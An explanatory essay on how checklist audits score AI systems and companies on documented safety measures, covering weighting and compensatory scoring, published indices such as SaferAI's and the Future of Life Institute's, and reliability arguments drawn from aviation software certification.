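# Checklist audits that score AI systems on documented safety measures

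## What a checklist audit checks

A checklist audit scores an AI system, or the company that built it, against a list of safety measures. The auditor looks for evidence of each measure and awards points accordingly. Many checklists use presence-based scoring, which means a measure earns points for being documented, regardless of its effect.

Suppose a bank wants to buy a language model for drafting customer letters and hires an auditor to assess it. One item on the auditor's checklist is whether the developer checked the model for backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the input. The developer provides a report of a scan that found none, and the auditor awards the points and moves on to the next item.

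*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) sets out 62 controls, each scored from 0 to 3. One of them is backdoor detection after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a task. A project gets 0 for no check, 1 for ad hoc checks, 2 for scheduled ones, and 3 if the check is a gate in the automated pipeline that builds and tests each new version. The assessor has to find a configuration file, a log or some other inspectable record, and a control that leaves no visible trace counts as missing. The scale grades how regularly and how firmly the check is applied, so a project could earn a 3 with a scanner that misses most backdoors. Huang and colleagues state explicitly that the framework does not predict how often incidents will happen.

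There are good reasons to include a backdoor scan on the checklist. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) recommended auditing every production model for backdoors. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes backdoors in training data and in third-party checkpoints (saved copies of a model that someone else trained) as hard to find and even harder to remove. Because backdoors are hard to find, a developer's report that a scan found nothing may mean that the model is clean or that the scan was weak.

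### Four questions behind one tick

The bank's auditor could have been asking whether a record of the measure exists, whether anyone carried the measure out, whether it works, or whether the system caused less harm because of it.

Some audits aim only to establish whether a record exists, and reading the report is enough to settle that. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) includes a coding manual for documents that report AI test scores. Each item scores 2 if the document reports it, 1 if the document partially reports it, and 0 if it is absent. For the item on keeping a model isolated during a test, a document earns the full 2 by reporting any one of four safeguards: restricted network access, a cleaned-up test environment, a review of the transcripts, or monitoring of the boundary.

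To confirm that the developer ran the scan, the auditor would need logs showing which version of the model was scanned, when, and with what settings. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which covers AI built into the operating systems of personal devices, distinguishes two modes of assessment. In "documentary mode", an assessor judges what public documents support. "Implementation mode" adds probes of the running system and records of what it did. On the paper's scale of 0 to 3, a bare policy statement earns at most 1, and a control designed or configured for the specific feature can earn 2. A 3 requires an enforced control, protected audit records, and tests that include attempts to make the control fail, so it also requires some evidence about whether the control works.

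The scan is effective if it reduces the risk it is supposed to reduce. One way to test this would be to plant backdoors in copies of the model and count how many the scan catches. A report of "no backdoors found" doesn't include that count. Even real test results can mislead. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a common kind of evidence, in which auditors alter the questions in a safety benchmark (a standard set of test items) to see whether it measures what it claims to. They identified five kinds of fault in the testing pipeline that could by themselves produce a conclusion, without leaving any sign in the reported numbers. They then applied a six-point set of checks to their own results, from two models and five benchmarks, and none was confirmed. The case study is small, but the researchers were checking their own work for faults, which an auditor working from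 a finished report usually can't do.

The last question is about outcomes, meaning what the system does or causes in use, including failures and harm. A measure's effectiveness doesn't determine outcomes. A very good scan prevents nothing if nobody planted a backdoor, and a model that nobody scanned may run for years without incident. To learn whether the scan reduced harm, someone would have to compare systems in use, with and without it, over time.

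A presence-based score shows that a record exists and sometimes that somebody did what the record describes. The rubric from Huang and colleagues provides stronger evidence that the work was done, since a log from a build pipeline is a fairly good sign that a check ran. The isolation item in *Benchmark Contamination* is weaker because the assessor sees only what a document reports.

### Audits, tests and measures

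*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, and communicating the results to the people concerned. By that definition, a pure checklist audit obtains evidence but does little to evaluate it.

Robustness testing, another frequent item on these lists, examines whether a system still behaves acceptably under unusual or hostile inputs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the images contain a stated amount of random noise. The test produces an accuracy figure, and the auditor has to judge whether that figure, together with any other evidence, is enough to support the claim of robustness,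 and to say how far that judgement extends. Good results under noise do not establish robustness in other conditions, such as fog or a change in lighting. An auditor who gives credit for robustness testing without recording the conditions therefore leaves out most of the information the test provided.

Monitoring means watching a system in use for signs of failure or misuse, and responding to them. Auditors can easily forget the response when scoring. For example, the scale from Huang and colleagues rates monitoring of a language model as none, ad hoc, partly live, or live with alerts, and a system could get the top rating even if nobody read the alerts.

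All of these are measures, meaning things a developer does to try to reduce a risk. Other writers call them mitigations, safeguards or controls. Some definitions cover only actions that work. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Taken literally, this means nobody could list an action as a mitigation before knowing that it works. In practice people list actions by their purpose, so it seems better to define them that way.

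### Auditing a system and auditing a company

The bank's auditor examined a model, but other auditors examine how the organisation behind it works, including who may halt a release, how staff report problems and what the company does after an incident. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, calls these approaches technology-oriented and process-oriented, respectively. A technology-oriented audit tests what a system outputs for different inputs, and outsiders can often run one without the developer's permission. A process-oriented audit assesses governance and quality management, and generally requires the company's cooperation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes the European Union's AI Act as largely process-oriented because the Act requires developers to have data management practices, technical documentation and archived logs.

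Terminology varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for the technology-oriented kind and uses "assurance" for both kinds together. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues distinguish governance audits of the company, model audits before release, and application audits of products that others build on the model. Comparing two "audited" systems therefore requires knowing which kind of audit each one had.

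Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should look at the whole company, because risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. In their view, an auditor who evaluates one component and draws a conclusion about the organisation makes an error of abstraction. They want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, and they grade audits by how much assurance each provides. They also warn that without high standards, auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

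*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers company-level audits of the technical and organisational systems around a model, such as usage monitoring and incident response. Such an audit can establish whether the company would detect a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions), but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

Scoring a company from its published documents moves the assessor one step further from the system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying and managing severe risks from their models, and supports its scores with quoted text. One framework received 50% on a criterion about evidence that its safeguards would be sufficient. The assessors commended the company for describing ways to test its safeguards, but marked it down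 because the tests were only "potential" and the descriptions rather general. This is more demanding than ticking a box because the document mentions testing, but the assessors are still judging a text, and a company could score well before running any of the tests.

### What the lists contain

Saeri and colleagues provide the best available account of what such lists include. They extracted 831 distinct measures from 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and proposed legislation, and sorted them into 23 subcategories.

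| Subcategory | Measures | Share of all 831 | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 15% | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7% | 7 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 6% | 9 |
| System documentation | 37 | 4% | 10 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 1% | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 1% | 5 |
| Conflict of interest protections | 8 | 1% | 3 |

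Testing and auditing is the most frequent subcategory of advice to developers, just ahead of risk management. An auditor who gives credit for following that advice is giving points for the existence of a check. Model alignment, which covers technical methods for making a system understand and keep to human values and intentions, accounts for nine entries.

Two documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, so these counts depend heavily on how finely those two divide their advice. Saeri and colleagues caution that frequency does not necessarily reflect importance or rate of adoption. They also note that their taxonomy records the presence of measures without evaluating their effectiveness, and that many of the measures come with no statement of which risk they should reduce. They suggest that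 regulators could use the taxonomy to turn general obligations into measurable criteria, and that auditors could use it to break their work into parts. These limitations are acceptable in a catalogue, but a score made by assigning points to its entries would not measure effectiveness either.

### How common the form is

Nobody seems to have counted presence-based audits directly. The nearest evidence comes from *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, in which Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on what they call system integration audits. These audits look beyond the model to how components, surroundings and other systems fit together. Among the 58 documents, 53.4% described audits that produce quantitative metrics, 34.5% binary or discrete results, and 17.2% sets of questions. The shares overlap because an audit produced about three types of output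 on average.

The 34.5% covers discrete results, meaning any pass/fail or categorical verdict, so it is not the share of checklist audits. A system might pass because its error rate stayed below 2% on the agreed test, which depends on how it behaved, or because a test report is on file, which depends only on whether the document exists. A checklist audit can also produce a number, since a score of 74 out of 100 may be just a sum of ticks. The review shows that categorical verdicts and question sets are ordinary products of AI auditing, but it is unknown how many of them give credit for a document's existence.

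Nearly two-thirds of the documents in the sample (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an audit approach rather than apply an existing one, and the database searches date from November 2024. The figures are therefore a better guide to how researchers thought audits should look at that time than to current practice in companies.

### Where the form comes from

AI auditors inherited the checklist from older trades. Mökander traces the word "audit" to the Latin for a hearing, which the Romans used for official examinations of oral accounts. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required directors to give investors audited financial statements. Until the 1980s, auditors mostly checked past transactions against a baseline. Then they began to assess organisations' processes for handling risk. An auditor can confirm that a process exists without learning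 what it achieves, so this change made it possible for audits to give credit for a process simply because it was in place.

Safety auditing grew out of the dangerous workplaces of nineteenth-century Britain, and its standard methods include checklists and interviews. Mökander quotes one definition in which safety auditors check that what a business does "in reality" matches both what it says it does and what it should do. He also reports the common complaint that safety audits can become box-ticking, which wastes resources and can create a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely.

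Quality auditing added the inspection of suppliers and components. Davis and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 13485, under which makers of medical devices audit their suppliers, and aerospace, where integration audits go back to the 1960s. Aerospace certification requires an external, independent auditor, a recognised standard, and evidence from tests at the same level as the fault in question, so a fault in the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft. AI auditing has adopted the checklist faster than the independent auditors and recognised standards that made it credible. Most of the 58 AI audits had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

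People who accept all this still disagree about how much a documented measure should count. Some think documented attempts are a usable proxy for safety when nobody can guarantee outcomes. Others think the presence of a measure is too weak a sign of safety to earn any points. A third group would award points based on how well someone has checked that each measure works.

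## How documented measures are turned into a score

Suppose the bank's auditor must now compare two language models and report one score for each. She has to choose the criteria (the checklist items, each with a scoring rule), decide which documents count as evidence, assign each measure a level, weight each criterion, and combine the results. Any of these choices can change which model scores higher.

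### From documents to a number

The auditor chooses robustness testing, a backdoor check, monitoring, access control (limits on who can use or alter the model) and incident response (a plan for when something goes wrong) as her criteria. She could have based this list on a published standard, past incidents or a catalogue of known attacks. A measure she leaves off the list cannot affect the score, however much it matters in practice.

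Next, the auditor decides what to accept as evidence. A strict auditor might want logs, while a lenient one might accept a paragraph in a policy. She also needs a rule for missing evidence. If a developer provides nothing on a criterion, she can give it 0, or she can mark it "not applicable" and leave it out of the total, which is much more favorable to the developer.

She takes the levels from Huang and colleagues' scale, where 0 means no evidence of a measure, 1 occasional use, 2 regular use, and 3 automatic enforcement. She weights each criterion by how important she thinks it is, giving 3 to robustness testing and monitoring, 2 to the backdoor check, and 1 to each of the others.

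The usual way to combine all this is a weighted average. The auditor multiplies each level by its weight, adds up the results, and divides by the most points a system could have earned. If s₁ is the level on the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and there are n criteria, then:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (3 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ))

The 3 is there because it is the top level on her scale. Her results look like this:

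| Criterion | Weight | System A: level | System A: points | System B: level | System B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness testing | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Backdoor check | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Access control | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Incident response | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | | 24 of 30 (80%) | | 20 of 30 (67%) |

System A wins comfortably, even though its developer has no record of checking for backdoors. This is compensatory scoring, in which adding or averaging points lets strength on one criterion offset absence on another. If the auditor instead scored each system by its lowest level on any criterion, B would win with 2 to A's 0. Multiplying the levels would have a similar effect, since a single 0 makes the product 0.

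A's lead also depends on the earlier choices. If the auditor raises the weight of the backdoor check from 2 to 4, both systems get 24 points out of 36. If she switches to a yes-or-no checklist, B gets 100% because it has some record of every measure, while A stays at 80%. If A's developer persuades her that a backdoor check is not applicable, perhaps because the company trained the model itself, A gets 24 points out of 24.

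The scale puts the levels in order, but the steps between them may not be equal. Going from no check to an occasional one might reduce risk much more than going from a regular check to an automatic one, or much less. If the auditor assigned 2.5 points to level 2, B would get 25 points and score higher than A, although neither system had changed.

Averaging makes sense when the measures can substitute for one another, as two filters that block the same harmful requests can to some extent. But a login system can't make up for a missing backdoor check, because a backdoor planted during training stays in the model no matter who logs in. The lowest-level rule suits measures that are all necessary, but it gives a developer with one 0 no credit for improving anything else. Designers of real schemes have handled this in different ways, and few score presence alone.

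### A checklist without points

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has published a checklist for auditing AI systems. According to the EDPB's *AI Auditing* page, the Spanish authority started the project and an outside expert, Gemma Galdon Clavell, carried it out. The documents express her views, which do not necessarily reflect the Board's official position.

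In Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), the auditor first records whether eight kinds of document exist, including a data protection impact assessment, data-sharing agreements and a transparency report. For each, the auditor enters "available" with a link, "non available" with a justification, or "N/A". A long list of questions follows, many of them about whether the developer has documented something or set up a procedure. On robustness, for example, the auditor looks for evidence that someone has assessed how the system behaves in unexpected environments. Up to this point, the auditor records only whether these measures are present and awards no points.

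To test for bias, the inspector also has to define the groups that might suffer discrimination, compare the system's output with a benchmark or with known correct answers, examine the training data, and calculate fairness metrics. Galdon Clavell suggests starting with the risk difference, p₁ − p₂, and the risk ratio, p₁ ÷ p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which two groups receive some outcome. If a system turns down 30% of loan applicants from one group and 20% from another, the risk difference is 10 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5. These figures measure the system's behavior, so a developer can't get a good result just by filing a policy.

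The adversarial audit is optional, although Galdon Clavell highly recommends it for high-risk systems and for those that learn without labelled examples. The auditor collects data on the system in use, for instance by interviewing users or by creating fake profiles to see how the system treats them. Galdon Clavell points out that this also lets the auditor verify that the developer's information is complete and accurate.

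The checklist has no formula for a score. One of the project's two companion papers proposes leaflets with accessible information for people who buy AI systems or are affected by them, according to Mondaq's *The European Data Protection Board Published the Results of the AI Auditing*. The other, *Proposal for Algo-scores* (Galdon Clavell, 2024), proposes a letter grade. Galdon Clavell considers two consumer labels as models. Nutri-Score, used on food packaging, weighs points for good ingredients such as fibre against points for bad ones such as sugar. She rejects this approach because it would let good practices compensate for bad ones, which many people would probably find unacceptable in AI. The EU's energy label for appliances relies on an agreed unit of measurement, such as watts, and AI has no such unit.

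Her solution is to award letters for completing and documenting certain exercises. These include risk assessments, model cards (published descriptions of a model), red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and regular bias audits. Developers could add up to three pluses to their letter for extra effort, such as having an independent auditor verify the information. She adopts this presence-based scoring because nobody has agreed on anything better to measure.

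Galdon Clavell's proposal is a sketch that does not specify how many exercises earn which letter, or what would stop a developer from offsetting weak areas with strong ones, as Nutri-Score allows. She describes an earlier label that addresses the offsetting problem by rating AI systems separately on six values, such as privacy and reliability, with minimum requirements for each rating. A group at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, proposed it in 2019. Galdon Clavell considers it by far the most developed method of its kind, but says it doesn't seem to have caught on.

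### Grading written commitments

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, gives percentage scores to companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the company doesn't mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard.

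On this scale, Stelling and colleagues give more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", because outsiders can hold a company to the first. This is the scheme's main difference from pure presence scoring. A company that mentions outside audits in passing earns much less than one that commits to them in detail. The researchers acknowledge that a well-described process may still be a poor one.

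They combine the levels using weighted averages, with the weights set by their own judgement of what matters most. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. For some criteria they take the highest score of several alternatives, so a company that doesn't evaluate its models rigorously itself can still get full marks if it commissions rigorous evaluations from others. This also lets a strong measure compensate for a weak one, but only when both serve the same purpose.

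| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
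| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of peers | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

The bottom row shows that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score only 51%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and they note that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing frameworks than for judging whether any of them is good enough.

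Averaging also affects how companies compare. xAI scored 5% on risk treatment, the dimension that covers the safeguards themselves. That was the lowest of the twelve companies, but its scores on other dimensions raised its overall score to 16%, the same as NVIDIA's. Anthropic had the highest overall score, one point above OpenAI. If each company were scored by its weakest dimension instead, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 28% to 21%, just as System B beats System A under the lowest-level rule.

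### Scoring controls by the attacks they leave open

Huang and colleagues limit compensation by relating each measure to the attacks it is supposed to prevent. They start from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and of mitigations that help against each technique. For every mitigation they specify which controls are mandatory and which are alternatives to one another. They then calculate its strength from the control scores:

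strength = the smaller of (the lowest mandatory control, the highest alternative control)

Suppose a mitigation has mandatory controls at 3 and 2, and alternatives at 0 and 1. The lowest mandatory control is 2 and the highest alternative is 1, so the mitigation has a strength of 1, the lower of the two. If a mitigation has no controls of one kind, that part of the calculation counts as 3 and has no effect.

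The mitigations for each attack technique are divided into core ones, which directly block the attack, and optional ones, which provide a second line of defence. These are used to calculate how feasible the attack remains, with a higher number meaning a more feasible attack.

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | All core mitigations have at least 1, but one of them has only 1 or an optional one has 0 |
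| 1 | All core mitigations have at least 2, but one of them has only 2 or an optional one has only 1 |
| 0 | All core mitigations have 3, and all optional ones have at least 2 |

In the bank's comparison, if a backdoor check were mandatory for a core mitigation against some attack, System A would get the worst rating for that attack, regardless of its other scores. System B, with every control at 2, would get a rating of 1.

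The researchers tried the method on five open-source projects. They scored only 15 of the 62 controls, because companies usually keep the evidence for the rest, such as internal reviews and incident drills, outside public code repositories. For each project, they rated 54 attack techniques and multiplied each rating by an impact level, which they fixed at 2 because they didn't know how people were using the software. They then added up the results to get a summary index with a maximum of 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

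They then set the scores of eight controls to 3, including vulnerability scanning, incident response and performance monitoring, and recalculated the index without modifying the software. For KServe, a platform for running AI models, the index fell from 198 to 184. For Cassava Example, a demonstration project for classifying cassava leaves, it fell from the maximum of 324 to 266.

Huang and colleagues define worst-case risk as the highest product of feasibility and impact for any single technique. It stayed at 6, the highest value possible in the experiment, in all five projects. KServe had 19 techniques with a feasibility of 3 both before and after. Since an attacker needs only one technique that works, the unchanged worst case may matter more than the fall in the total. The total is a compensatory score, even though the researchers took care to avoid compensation in the ratings that go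 into it.

In a smaller test, the researchers modified copies of KServe and vLLM, another tool for running models, by adding two controls, an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic scan of the code for security flaws. In each project, one technique's feasibility fell from 1 to 0, which takes 2 points off the index.

Huang and colleagues also tested making every relevant control mandatory, which is close to the lowest-level rule. All five projects then scored 324, both before and after the eight controls rose to 3, so the index could no longer distinguish careful projects from careless ones.

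The paper formally proves that the evaluator, the program that turns control scores into feasibility ratings, follows its rules. The researchers used a solver to search for any combination of scores that would break those rules, and 302 searches found none. This establishes that every combination of scores produces a rating between 0 and 3 for every technique, that the ratings follow the conditions in the right order, and that raising a control's score never causes an attack to be rated as easier. The last property matters for incentives because without it a developer could get a worse result by improving security.

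None of this shows that the ratings are accurate. The researchers report no attempts to attack the projects, so they provide no evidence that techniques rated 0 are harder to carry out than techniques rated 3. The proof would still hold if they had matched controls to the wrong attacks.

### Leaving the weights to experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine AI companies using 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence from public documents, news reports and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded each domain as a whole, without fixed weights, and each expert decided how much to count each indicator.

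The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. A company could therefore make up for a failing grade on its safety framework with a good one for sharing information.

Some of the 37 indicators are close to pure presence scoring, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models), has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or completed the institute's own survey. But the index also includes results from four sets of safety benchmarks, and a record of major incidents and how each company responded. These give the experts some evidence of how the systems behave, which the SaferAI scores do not.

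The benchmark and incident indicators all belong to the Current Harms domain, which makes up one sixth of the overall grade and also includes watermarking, user privacy and military use. Nobody can say how much the benchmarks and incidents contribute to a company's final grade, because one expert might base a judgement mostly on incidents and another mostly on privacy. SaferAI, by contrast, uses fixed weights, so anyone who disagrees with them can substitute others and recalculate.

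The two schemes also overlap. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the institute uses SaferAI's set of indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own experts do the grading. Agreement between the two schemes about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two entirely separate assessments.

### How far scorers agree

Two people using the same rubric and the same files can arrive at different scores. Huang and colleagues had a second assessor rescore KServe and vLLM on 15 controls each. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were one level apart in 11 of the other 12. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.41. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones was 0.73.

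The exception was vulnerability scanning in KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. Most of the disagreements arose where the documentation described a practice but no file showed the project enforcing it. Auditors most need a clear rubric in those cases. Adding up the scores can also hide disagreements. Both assessors gave vLLM a total of 12 out of 45, although they disagreed about four controls.

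This test was small, but it at least measured the disagreement. At SaferAI, two more researchers reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. That should make the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show whether a separate team would have reached the same ones. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they differed.

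The choice of documents can make a bigger difference than any of this. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that rates companies on their safety practices, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The schemes use different criteria, so Google DeepMind's matching scores are a coincidence, but the gap between the companies is 1 percentage point in the first scheme and 15 in the second.

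Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in what each scheme counts. They read only the safety frameworks, while other raters also consider safety research and model cards, which presumably helps Google DeepMind. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and makes fairly detailed commitments to monitor models after release, and its 41% for risk modelling was the highest of the twelve. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

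SaferAI's 2024 assessment covered all of a company's public documents, but the researchers narrowed the scope to frameworks for the later one. They wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot. They also argue that a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper. If its framework doesn't mention the practice, an assessor can't know whether the company still does it. Assessors who agree about what every document means would still score this practice differently if only some of them accepted research papers as evidence.

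These are reasonable grounds for reading only frameworks, but the resulting score rates a document and does not rank how safely the companies operate. The one-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind is also too small to mean much. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so three such changes would be enough to reverse the order. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the researchers disclose this as a potential conflict of interest.

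An alternative is to grade a framework's quality. Alaga and colleagues (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two, credibility and robustness, concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Three concern whether the company is likely to follow it, and two concern whether outsiders can check. To grade credibility, an expert looks for a plausible causal path from the company's safeguards to lower risk and for supporting empirical evidence, so describing the safeguards at length isn't enough to earn an A.

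Alaga and colleagues advise against combining the seven grades into one. They point out that a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even if it got an A for everything else. If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, that framework would average 71%. If an overall grade is needed, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight, so that a very low score in one area greatly lowers the result. But the weights in their formula would not affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's result by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power greater than one.

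A measure's quality is also harder to grade consistently than its presence. Alaga and colleagues expect graders to differ over abstract criteria such as robustness, especially in the middle of the scale, and they note that few people have the expertise to do the grading. They suggest, among other things, a Delphi study, in which experts grade a framework separately, read each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can then change their grades. This would probably bring the grades closer together, but the researchers warn that participants may be swayed by the most prominent experts rather than the strongest arguments.

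## The case for giving credit for documented attempts

Galdon Clavell would award letter grades for completed exercises because nobody has agreed on anything better to measure. This is a short version of the proxy argument. An auditor who can't find out whether a system will cause harm can instead score what the developer did to prevent harm, which she can observe and which tends to go with safety.

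The scorers discussed so far give their reasons only in passing, but aircraft engineers have been more explicit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a draft of DO-178B, the guidelines for certifying aircraft software. Its drafters had looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors and found none they could trust to the level required, so they gave guidance on good practice and documentation rather than set a numerical limit on that probability.

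Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of what safety required. Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reported that others were citing arguments like theirs to defend the guidelines. These people reasoned that if nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate, it was right to certify software without a demonstration.

### What clean tests can rule out

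Suppose a bank's language model has some probability p of putting one customer's account details into another customer's letter. If errors in different letters are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean test, a tester can look for the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

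Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. It gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when there are more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can therefore rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

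For the bank, 300 clean letters rule out an error rate above 1%, and 3,000 rule out a rate above 0.1%. To claim fewer than one error in a million, the tester needs about three million clean letters. If one error turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of letters tested, so she needs about 4.7 million. One in a million is a reasonable target, since a bank that sends ten million letters a year would still make about ten such errors.

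Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with much stricter targets. The usual requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They calculated what a tester could conclude from t₀ hours without failure if she began with no knowledge of the system:

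probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for some time without failure, the probability that it will run for the same length of time again without failure is one half. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, someone would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 units after the 130th, a less than fourfold increase, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000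 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester has to run the system for a long time again before trusting it. AI developers face the same difficulty whenever they retrain a model.

This argument applies only to rare failures. If a model gets one letter in 50 wrong, a test of 300 letters will almost certainly reveal the problem, so an auditor who can run that test doesn't need a proxy.

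### Combining precautions with tests

DO-178B is a checklist of 66 objectives, such as reviewing work, writing plans and tracing each requirement to the code and tests. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet all 66, and the next three levels down have to meet 65, 57 and 28. The tolerable failure rate rises as the consequences become less severe, from one in a billion hours to one in ten million and then one in 100,000. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, calls this a conundrum, because the objectives all concern whether the software is correct, and it isn't obvious why meeting more of them should make failures rarer.

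His answer draws on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others. Careful work raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never have a safety failure however long people use it. Perfect software doesn't fail, so:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators set the first term, the probability that the software is imperfect, to 1. They then rely on extensive testing, typically to show that the software fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. Rushby points out that if they accepted that careful development leaves at most a one in ten chance of imperfection, they could get the same assurance by testing to one in 100. By the rule of three, that would reduce the number of trials needed without a failure from about 3,000 to about 300.

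This is a good argument for counting precautions as evidence, but the auditor needs a figure for P(imperfect), which a list of completed items doesn't provide. Rushby could offer only a rough estimate for aircraft. He thought recent software might fail about once in ten million hours, or more often, and that testing might account for a factor of 1,000 in that rate. The work done to meet the strictest level of DO-178B would then leave about a one in 10,000 chance of imperfection.

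The idea of perfection is also hard to apply to a language model as a whole, since nobody expects one never to make a mistake. The idea makes more sense for a narrow property. A model either contains a particular backdoor or it doesn't, so a competent scan could reduce the first term even if the auditor has no way to test for the trigger.

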